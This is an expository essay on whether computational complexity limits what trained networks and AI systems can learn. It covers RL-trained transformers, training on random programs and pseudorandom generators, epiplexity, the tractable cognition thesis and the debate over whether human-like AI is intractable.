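Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, letting the model write its own reasoning steps and rewarding it if the final answer is right. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this training can teach the model useful steps.

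The task has two separate chains of n points each. The input lists all the links in any order and gives a starting point, and the model has to output the last point in the same chain. A transformer can't always do this in one pass if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but a one-layer transformer can do it by writing down one point after another. At first, the model has only a slight bias toward moving forward and often jumps to an unrelated point.

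If a fixed share of the training examples start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow the links in training time proportional to n², and it then also succeeds from much more distant starting points. If every example starts at a distance from the end proportional to n, the model's behaviour hardly changes until the training time is exponential in n.

Once the model has jumped, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries no information about its other steps. If one step in ten is a jump, a 3-step route avoids jumps 73% of the time, but a 100-step route avoids them only about once in 38,000 attempts.

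The proof relies on a greatly simplified transformer and exact gradients, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it on systems of equations where solving for one variable requires solving for others first, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
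| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

So a learner may need much less help than the earlier theorems assume. Someone has to supply easier problems of the same kind, but not worked solutions. Easy examples would also make parity simple to learn, since the correct answer for an input with a single 1 shows whether that position is in the hidden set.

This kind of help has limits. Anyone who had the answers could compute the rewards for right answers, so these rewards contain no more information than the answers. The theorems about learning from final labels therefore also apply to this kind of reinforcement learning. A pseudorandom function, for example, has no easy inputs to start from.

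### Constants, context and tools

The limits on a single pass apply as inputs grow without bound, so they don't rule out any particular input length. For example, combining 1,000 rearrangements of the cups in pairs takes ten rounds, and a large model has more than ten layers. Even a polynomial number of written steps can be far too many to be practical. An algorithm that takes n³ steps would need a billion written tokens for a 1,000-token input. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so this would take about 10^18 comparisons.

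The result about P also assumes that the text can grow with the problem, and that the precision of the model's numbers grows slightly with the problem too. But every real model has a maximum context length. Joshi and colleagues point out that a rule that sees only the last d bits of its own output can't do a calculation that needs more than d bits of memory, however long it runs. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the chain or the context.

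These theorems describe a transformer working alone, but current systems can often save files and run code. Files provide memory beyond the context, and a program can take a million steps in one call, which saves the model from writing a million tokens. If the model and its tools together run in polynomial time, however, they are still a polynomial-time learner, so the cryptographic limits still apply.

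## Experiments: what trained networks extract from data in limited time

The theorems about transformers establish little about what ordinary training achieves on data with many kinds of pattern. One direct test is to train a network on samples from a time-limited version of Solomonoff's universal mixture. Computing the universal mixture's predictions is infeasible, but running random programs generates samples from the time-limited version. If a large enough network minimised its log loss on enough of these samples, its predictions would approach those of the time-limited mixture.

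### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated programs in a language with seven instructions, which move along a tape, change the number in the current cell, loop or print. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, in three sizes, on 64 million of these sequences per network. The largest transformer had six layers.

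The ideal predictor's loss on this data is infeasible to compute, so they used an upper bound, the length in bits of the program that generated each sequence after its obviously useless instructions were deleted. Every kind of network had a lower average loss than this bound, without seeing the programs. But they describe the bound as loose, and only about one in 5,000 random programs printed anything without a regular pattern. They later adjusted the probability of each instruction, which raised this share to 2.5%, and proved that the resulting mixture is still universal, but they had not yet retrained the networks on the richer data.

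The networks could be compared exactly with the ideal predictor on sequences from random suffix trees, where that predictor is context tree weighting. The largest transformer matched it, with nearly identical predictions at each symbol, and the largest LSTM (a recurrent network with longer-lasting memory) came close. Predictions in these trees could depend on up to 24 previous bits, but half of the trees ignored the past completely, and contexts of 11 bits or more were rare. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to average over many small trees, but it is weaker evidence about large ones.

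A third dataset mixed 15 tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin. Transformers trained only on random programs transferred a little of what they had learned to these tasks.

On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, the transformers' predictions deteriorated quickly after position 256, and their regret was often ten times that of the other networks. The transformers had learned to predict well within the training length, a narrower skill than finding the rule behind a sequence. Solomonoff's mixture improves as a sequence gets longer, because more data can only help it identify the program.

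These results are consistent with the cryptographic theorems. A particular program of nine instructions comes up about once in 40 million samples, so the training data include only a tiny fraction of longer programs. Code of 3,000 bits, the length assumed earlier for a secure generator, would take about 1,000 of these instructions. Such a program would almost never appear, so failing on it completely would barely affect a network's average performance.

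Follow-up work has examined both the ideal and the training method. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* points out that a learner trained on a universal computer's output should ideally spread its belief over many possible universal distributions. Doing this is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's own method. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that pre-training on random computation is feasible. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to execute random programs in a simplified but universal programming language. It then correctly ran human-written programs, including ones for binary multiplication and for solving logical formulas. But their network is given the program's text, whereas in induction the learner sees only the output and has to find the program.

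Researchers disagree about what these results imply for language models. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt could be a sign that they approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison, though its test covers only 11,250 short binary rules and is meant as an illustration.

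### Weak random-number generators

Random programs hardly ever produce difficult sequences, so other researchers have chosen difficult ones deliberately. Pseudorandom generators for simulations and games, unlike those for cryptography, only have to pass standard statistical tests. The simplest is the linear congruential generator, which multiplies the last number by a, adds c and keeps the remainder modulo m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it gives

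1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, …

The numbers look irregular, but their last binary digits alternate between 1 and 0, and their last two digits repeat every four steps. In general, if m is a power of two and the generator produces every possible number before repeating, the kth digit from the right repeats every 2^k steps.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on values of a and c not seen in training. With a fixed modulus, a two-layer network reached 100% accuracy for moduli up to 2^32. For m = 2,048, one layer with a single attention head was enough. They found that this network copies the lowest digits from an earlier number, going back by the largest power of two that fits in the sequence so far, and computes the remaining digits from other earlier numbers. Its accuracy therefore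 jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When the modulus also varied, the networks needed at least three layers and could predict sequences with unseen moduli up to 2^16. One attention head estimated the modulus by finding the largest number so far.

The context they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of m. Since m = 2^k for a generator with a k-bit state, the context doubles with every four bits and so grows exponentially with k. Algebra needs only three numbers to find a and c. In the example, the first two differences are 7 and 3, so 7a must leave remainder 3 modulo 16, which gives a = 5 and then c = 8 − 5 = 3. The same calculation works for every such generator when m is a known power of two. Gradient descent found a real regularity but did not find this much better method, which also runs in polynomial time.

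Permuted congruential generators, including the default in the Python library NumPy, hide the state by shifting, mixing and discarding some of its bits. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks of up to about 50 million parameters on scaled-down versions of these generators and again tested them on new values of a and c. The networks needed a context of about √m/2 numbers to predict with 90% accuracy.

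| Size of the state | Numbers needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 128 |
| 18 bits | 256 |
| 20 bits | 512 |
| 22 bits | 1,024 |
| 128 bits, as in NumPy (extrapolated) | about 9 × 10^18 |

An attack from 2020 recovers the state of a 128-bit version from 64 outputs, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack starts with the multiplier and the exact design, which the networks had to infer. A network given only one bit of each number from a simpler generator with a 16-bit state still predicted the next bit with 95% accuracy after 256 bits. There are about 2^45 combinations of multiplier, increment and starting state, so somewhat more than 45 bits could in principle be enough to identify the one in use.

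These generators are insecure by design. Tao and Barkeshli leave secure ones to future work. The neural attacks on lattice encryption described earlier have succeeded mostly on unusually simple secrets.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Accuracy on one task doesn't show how much a limited learner could get from the data in general. Shannon's information theory doesn't measure this either, because it assumes an observer with unlimited time. If a one-way function always gives different outputs for different inputs, the output contains complete information about the input, including the hard-core bit, which no fast program can guess much better than chance.

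In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure called usable information, or V-information, where V is the set of predictors that the observer can use. V might contain all functions that run in polynomial time, or all linear ones. The definition compares the best log loss with and without access to X:

- H_V(Y) is the lowest average of log2(1/f(Y)) over predictors f in V that ignore X.
- H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of log2(1/f(Y|X)) over predictors f in V that see X.
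- The usable information in X about Y is I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If Y is the hard-core bit and X is the one-way function's output, the information about Y that functions in V can extract from X is 1 bit when V contains every function and nearly 0 when V contains only fast ones. Inverting the one-way function takes a long time, but replacing X with the result raises the amount that fast functions can extract to 1 bit. In Shannon's theory, no processing of X can add information about Y.

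*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues, objects that V limits how long a predictor may run but not how long it may take to find. This matters when messages are encrypted under one fixed key. The set of all fast functions includes the decryption function with that key built in, so by this measure the messages are fully readable, even to someone with no hope of finding the key.

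Finzi and colleagues also want to separate what an observer can learn from what will always look random to it. They consider every program P that can compute its probabilities for the data X, and draw samples, within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises

length(P) + average of log2(1/P(X)).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe the data once the model is known. For the best program, P*, the first term is the epiplexity, S_T(X) = length(P*), and the second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = average of log2(1/P*(X)).

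A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A string of a million ones has little of either. For polynomial-time observers, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a random 256-bit seed has nearly as much entropy as coin tosses, and Finzi and colleagues prove that its epiplexity barely exceeds a constant. English text also has high entropy, but a good model of it must contain vocabulary, grammar and facts, which count as epiplexity.

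The theorem averages over random seeds. For the output of one particular seed, the best program is the generator's code with that seed built in. The definition therefore assigns the output 3,256 bits of structure and no randomness, although no fast learner could find the program. This is a version of the problem that the paper criticizes in V-information. The paper's measurements avoid the problem because they limit the time for training as well as prediction.

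### Measuring epiplexity

The simplest estimate of epiplexity comes from a training curve. It is the sum, over the whole run, of the network's loss on each new batch minus the final network's loss. The total is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for trivial data, where it falls at once. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate isn't rigorous, because it assumes that description lengths can be subtracted, which isn't valid in general under a time limit. They also use a sounder method, in which a second network learns from samples that the first one generates. This method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

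In one experiment, language models were trained to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates of a cellular automaton. The experiment compared three update rules that have almost equally short programs.

| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Hardly falls | High | Low |
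| 54 | Complex, with moving patterns | Keeps falling | Medium | High |

Kolmogorov complexity can't explain these differences, because given the starting row, a few lines of code produce the result in all three cases.

Another experiment resembles a tiny version of the seed problem. A network was given a row of 32 cells with h of them hidden and had to predict the row after four updates of rule 30. With enough training, its loss fell to h bits, the best that even an ideal reasoner could do. But the computation required grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network were learning to try all 2^h possibilities and discard those that didn't fit. That growth would make the same approach infeasible for a 256-bit seed.

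The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, listing either the moves before the final position or the final position before the moves. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and putting the position first gave higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training, the models that had seen the position first were clearly better than the others at judging who was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

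Finzi and colleagues also compared text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity. Images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random detail in the pixels. They suggest that text's high epiplexity helps explain why training on it improves performance on so many other tasks. Three datasets are weak evidence for this, and they caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure in the data is useful for any particular task.

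Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with their length, which is much weaker than the power-law growth they estimate for natural data. A low estimate is also hard to interpret, because a different network or training method might have found structure that this one missed.

### Short programs or fast ones?

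If networks resemble Solomonoff induction, they should favour simple rules before they see any data. Researchers can test this by setting a network's weights at random and recording which function it computes. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible functions of seven binary inputs. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2018 that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. In 2023 Chris Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by changing the range of the initial weights, and the networks then generalised worse when the target was simple. Micah Goldblum and colleagues found in the same year that language models are more likely to generate simple sequences than complex ones, even when their weights are random. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite such evidence as a reason for optimism about approximating Solomonoff induction from limited data.

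The work on binary functions measures simplicity with a Lempel–Ziv compressor, a fast program that looks for repeated passages. By this measure, a pseudorandom table of values would count as complex, although a short program can print it. The results therefore concern regularities that a fast program can detect, and don't show a preference for short programs in general. Gradient descent has great difficulty learning the parity of all the inputs when there are many of them, although a very short, fast program computes it.

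Rule 54 allows a more direct comparison because a model can predict a distant row in two ways. It can apply the rule repeatedly, which takes a short program and many steps, or it can learn which patterns move across the row and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program but fewer steps. Finzi and colleagues trained one model to output the final row directly and another to write out intermediate rows first. With a small computing budget, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it apparently learned more of the patterns. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply.

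Under a tight budget, training favoured a long, fast program, and with more time it favoured a short, slow one. A speed prior also trades program length against running time, but at a fixed rate. This experiment doesn't measure the rate for networks, and it compares two designs that people chose in advance. Finzi and colleagues consider the sudden drop unusual. For natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, because the short program, perhaps a simulation of physics, is far too slow to run.

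### Interpreting failures and successes

When Tao and Barkeshli trained a network from scratch on a generator with a 20-bit state, its accuracy was stuck at 4% after 75,000 steps, even with 640 numbers of context. A network of the same design made rapid progress when it started with weights from training on an 18-bit state, so the first result doesn't show that transformers can't learn this generator. Mixing in a few sequences from a smaller generator also helped, even when these made up only 1% of the data at first.

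A failed run is evidence about one combination of network, data and training schedule. A lower bound has to cover every fast algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. The cryptographic theorems do this, but they rely on an unproved assumption. Experiments can make such an assumption more credible, as failed attacks do for the security of a cipher, but they can't prove it.

Successful tests also support only limited conclusions. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on about 6,000 sequences from each source of data. If a network had made no serious error on any of them, we could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 2,000 sequences from the same source. The result would not show how well it handles rarer programs or a different mix of data.

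Li and Teng bound the extra error a network can make when the mix of sources differs from the training mix. Suppose the network's expected log loss is within η bits of the ideal on the training mix, and the new mix gives no source more than C times its old weight. The extra squared error is then at most of order log2(C) + C · η. For η = 0.01, ignoring constants, the bound is about 3 when C is 10 and about 113 when C is 10,000. They see this as a reason to add synthetic examples of tasks that are rare in the training data but important in use.

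## Arguments from human minds and working AI systems

People also generalise from limited data in limited time, on a much wider range of problems than these experiments covered. Some cognitive scientists therefore reject any theory of the mind that would require a brain to do too much computation. A few also argue that the hardness theorems make it infeasible to build a human-like mind by machine learning.

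### The tractable cognition thesis

Psychologists often describe a mental ability as a function from inputs to outputs. A theory of diagnosis, for example, might give the illness that a doctor will name for each set of symptoms. Experiments cover only a few inputs, so many functions fit the results. Marcello Frixione in 2001 and Iris van Rooij in 2008 proposed using complexity theory to narrow the choice. Van Rooij's tractable cognition thesis holds that human abilities must be computable with the time and memory that brains have. On this view, a theory that needs intractable computation is either wrong or leaves out whatever keeps the computation manageable.

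The simplest version of the thesis requires polynomial time. *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) discusses the objection that brains are finite, while growth rates concern arbitrarily large inputs. It replies that a hardness result limits the size of the problems people can solve comfortably, and that this limit varies by problem.

Van Rooij's version of the thesis requires only fixed-parameter tractability, so it allows exponential growth in a quantity that stays small in practice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of checking whether a set of sentences is consistent. If the sentences involve k basic claims, the obvious method tries all 2^k combinations of true and false. Seven claims, about as many as people can hold in working memory, have 128 combinations. With 300 claims, there are more combinations than atoms in the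 visible universe. The thesis therefore counts against a theory in which people keep all their beliefs consistent, but allows one in which they check only the few they are thinking about.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when a fast program can shrink every instance to an equivalent one whose size depends only on the parameter. For example, suppose k guards must watch every corridor in a building, where k is the parameter. A guard standing at a point can watch every corridor that meets there, and no two corridors link the same pair of points. If more than k corridors meet at one point, that point needs a guard, because otherwise each of those corridors would need its own guard at the other end. Once those guards are in place, each remaining guard can watch at most k of the unwatched corridors, so if more than k² are left, the task is impossible. With ten guards, a plan of a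 million corridors either shrinks to at most 100 or has no solution.

Besold and Robere point out that people in problem-solving experiments often replace a complex problem with a simpler one that has the same solution. The theorem gives psychologists a precise hypothesis to work with, but it doesn't show that brains use reductions of this kind.

### Bayesian theories and approximation

According to Besold and Robere, psychologists turned to Bayesian theories partly because the main logical theories of common-sense reasoning, in which new facts can overturn old conclusions, were NP-hard or worse. But exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard too. Many modellers replied that the brain only needs to approximate it.

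Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximation doesn't solve the problem by itself. One common Bayesian task is to find the most probable explanation of some evidence. In Cooper's network, 50 fair coins represent the variables of a 3-SAT formula, and a final node is true if the coins satisfy the formula. If the evidence is that the final node is true, an explanation is a way for the coins to have landed. All satisfying assignments are equally probable and every other assignment has a probability of 0, so finding the most probable explanation means solving 3-SAT. Accepting any explanation that is at least a millionth as probable as the best one doesn't make the task easier, because only satisfying assignments qualify.

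Kwisthout and colleagues accepted that brains may use approximate methods, such as random sampling, but argued that these methods also take exponential time on some inputs. Sampling, for example, is impractically slow when the evidence is very improbable. They argued that a theory that relies on such a method therefore has to explain why people don't face those inputs.

Some defenders of Bayesian models reply that the models describe the problem the mind solves and not the algorithm it uses, a distinction drawn by the neuroscientist David Marr. A cricketer who catches a high ball ends up where the laws of motion imply it will land, but she can get there without solving any equations, by running so that the angle of her gaze to the ball stays constant. A theory can correctly predict where she will run without describing the method she uses.

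This defence works if a shortcut reliably reaches the goal. If the goal is intractable even to approximate, every fast shortcut must miss it on some inputs. The model may still be a good standard for judging how well people reason, but it can't predict their behaviour until someone specifies where the shortcut works. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) recommends changing an intractable theory just enough to make it tractable and then testing the new version. Using hardness theorems this way, as a reason to look for a missing restriction, seems reasonable.

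### Is human-level AI intractable?

Van Rooij and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method and receives perfect samples of situations paired with the ways people behave in them. The engineer has to find a program of at most K bits that picks a human-like behaviour in new situations slightly more often than random choice would.

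The standard is deliberately low. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, and people might show 5 of them in any given situation, so random choice succeeds 5% of the time. The success rate only has to exceed chance by at least one over some fixed power of the situation's length, so 5.1% could be enough for situations of 1,000 bits. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than one over a fixed power of that length. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

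Their proof that the task is intractable starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is NP-hard by Hirahara's theorem on short programs. Someone supplies a source of inputs with labels of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a fast program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to decide which. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve it as follows:

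1. Treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K = k, and run the learning method.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times. Answer "perfect" if any program does noticeably better than guessing, and "chance" otherwise.

If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find a program that beats guessing. If it succeeds in one run in a thousand, the chance that 7,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 1,100. If no perfect program exists, nothing the method can output will beat guessing. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

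Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only superficially. They argue from an imagined engineer who has perfect data, can use any method and has to meet only a low standard. Real engineers lack these advantages, so their task must be at least as hard. The conclusion extends to single abilities such as language and reasoning, they argue, because engineers who could quickly model every part of the mind and join the parts together would have a fast way to model the whole.

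### The distribution in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof and the conclusion concern different data. The conclusion is about one distribution, human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on every distribution a fast program can sample, because any of them can arise in Perfect-vs-Chance.

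Guerzhoy shows the mistake by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The proof would apply equally to classifying the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test that neural networks learned to handle well in 2012, or to sorting pictures into dark and bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard to satisfy because satisfiability is NP-complete in general. The formula might have only two conditions in each clause, and a fast algorithm solves all such formulas.

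The objection also undermines the claim to a lower bound. Replacing one distribution with all samplable ones can make the engineer's task much harder, even though perfect data make it easier.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated it as significant that the distributions in the proof are samplable rather than arbitrary. If human thought is tractable, human behaviour is presumably samplable, but so are encrypted messages and strings of symbols that no person would produce. Proving that some samplable distributions are unlearnable therefore doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable. Cryptography already implied the more general result that such distributions exist, without limiting the length of the learner's program.

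The limit K on program length is a further weakness, because Hirahara's theorem doesn't rule out a fast learner whose program is much longer than the shortest. Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that an engineer who buys more memory simply gets a larger K. But each time K grows, the proof needs harder data, on which every program of the new length fails. The proof therefore doesn't apply to an engineer who keeps the same data and uses a bigger model.

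Someone could try to repair the argument by finding unlearnable behaviour within human behaviour. People can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including a cipher. Guerzhoy points out that the data might include the written working, which can make learning much easier, or computer code for the same algorithm. If the data leave out everything useful, the task becomes unnatural. No learner can predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret key, but other people can't either, so failing at this wouldn't make an AI system less human-like.

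### Comparing the claim with observation

Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail even the low standard in their theorem. This is easy to check for written replies. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so random choice practically never produces a human-like reply. A chatbot that produced one even once in a thousand attempts would beat random choice by enough to meet that standard, and current chatbots produce them in most ordinary conversations. The formal definition concerns situations of unlimited length, so no experiment could refute the theorem, and the theorem doesn't imply failure at the lengths people deal with.

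They also say that such systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but that could be true even of an excellent system. A system that is right in 99% of the situations that 100 bits can describe is still wrong in about 10^28 of them.

Their better evidence comes from tests that found differences between people and AI systems that had seemed human-like, for example in recognising speech or understanding less common features of language. These tests are a good reason not to treat a system as a model of the mind just because it performs well. They don't show that intractability caused the differences, since the training data or the design could also explain them.

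The tractable cognition thesis itself gives a reason to doubt the 2024 claim. Humans can learn, so according to the thesis, learning must be tractable. Every child learns to behave in human-like ways, largely from a limited sample of other people's behaviour, so at least one fast learner succeeds on this distribution. Children start with brains that evolution has shaped for the purpose, and engineers may never find a starting point that works as well. Guerzhoy accepts that possibility but notes that nobody has proved it. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable.

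Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes a related argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If that task is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. There is a third possibility, because intractability describes how the computation a task requires grows with its size, and evolution had to complete the task at only one size, with a whole planet and about four billion years. The argument does show that producing a language user is physically possible, but it could still take far more computation than any data centre can provide.

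### Do complexity limits keep AI weak?

Other writers accept that engineers may build human-level AI but argue that complexity will stop it from becoming much more capable. The technologist Ramez Naam gives an example in which the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could, with the same effort, design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so each generation would be weaker than the last.

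In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen breaks arguments of this kind into steps and rejects each one. The steps are that most useful tasks are NP-hard, so every agent can solve only small instances; that the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals; that it gains only slightly more from doing so; and that it therefore has only a slightly larger effect on the world.

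The reply to the first step is that agents rarely need exact solutions to the worst cases. Finding the shortest tour of a list of cities is NP-hard, but researchers have solved some lists of up to 85,900 places exactly. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can navigate well if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

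Gwern adds that two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ greatly in speed, hardware and programming. How much such advantages help depends on the task, as the table shows for an agent with a million times more computing power.

| Running time | Largest problem before | Largest problem after |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2^n | 100 | 120 |

In the last row, the critics are right that even a huge advantage in resources adds little. Gwern answers that a small advantage on one task can still have large consequences, because gains compound and an AI can run as many copies of itself. That depends on economics and competition, which complexity theory does not cover.

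The best answer to Gwern is average-case hardness, meaning that typical instances of a problem are hard. An agent facing such a problem can't rely on getting easy instances, and for some problems even a rough answer would be enough to solve the whole problem. Hard instances can also arise without a malicious designer. Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that if any fast process can generate typically hard instances of an NP problem, then some NP problem is hard on instances chosen uniformly at random. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which discusses this result, adds that we know little about how often people meet hard cases in everyday life.

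Cryptography is the clearest example. A million-fold increase in speed lets an attacker search keys that are 20 bits longer, and the defender can cancel this by adding 20 bits to the key. Gwern replies that spies seldom attack the mathematics. The US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post to install hidden hardware, tapped cables and obtained keys through legal orders. This is a good reply about power, since an agent can steal a secret, but it doesn't help a learner that has only a secure pseudorandom generator's output and has to predict the next bit. People can't predict it either, so the limit gives them no advantage over AI.

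### Finding proofs

In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of a given length. He speculated that the time needed might grow slowly enough with the proof's length for machines to settle a great many mathematical questions.

In modern terms, the problem is to decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most m symbols. This problem is in NP because a program such as Lean can check a proposed proof in time polynomial in its length. It is also NP-hard, because any 3-SAT formula can be turned into the statement "some assignment satisfies this formula". If the statement is true, a satisfying assignment and a check of each clause make a short proof. If it is false, no proof exists, provided the rules of proof lead only to true statements. A fast general method for finding short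 proofs would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

AI systems nevertheless proved major open conjectures in 2026. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October settled a question from 2002, and in November OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about 47 years old. Blind search couldn't have found these proofs, because a 50-symbol alphabet allows about 10^1,699 texts of only 1,000 symbols. So a system that has learned to guide its search can solve some natural instances of an NP-hard problem, including instances that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

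These results are strong evidence against the inference from "this problem is NP-hard in general" to "no machine will solve the cases we care about". Anyone who relied on that inference would have expected AI systems to fail at research mathematics. The 2024 argument about human-like AI uses the same inference, but the proofs don't directly test its conclusion, because finding a proof no person had found doesn't imitate human behaviour.

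These two successes are not evidence that finding proofs is easy in the worst case. Hardness concerns how the work grows over a whole family of statements, and for any single provable statement there is a fast program that prints the proof. The successes also don't establish how hard typical statements are, because mathematicians choose conjectures that they expect to have intelligible proofs, and companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. Nor do they contradict any theorem in complexity theory, since none implied that these particular conjectures were out of reach.

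In the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI*, one commenter notes that a general method for finding every proof up to a given length would be far more powerful than human intelligence. People do mathematics without such a method, so AI systems don't need one to do it better than people.

Some very simple proofs are still too hard to find. For example, a number might be the product of two random 1,000-digit primes, one of which ends in 7. That prime proves that the number has a smaller factor ending in 7, because a computer can check it with one division. This proof is far simpler than a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would be, but finding it requires factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.
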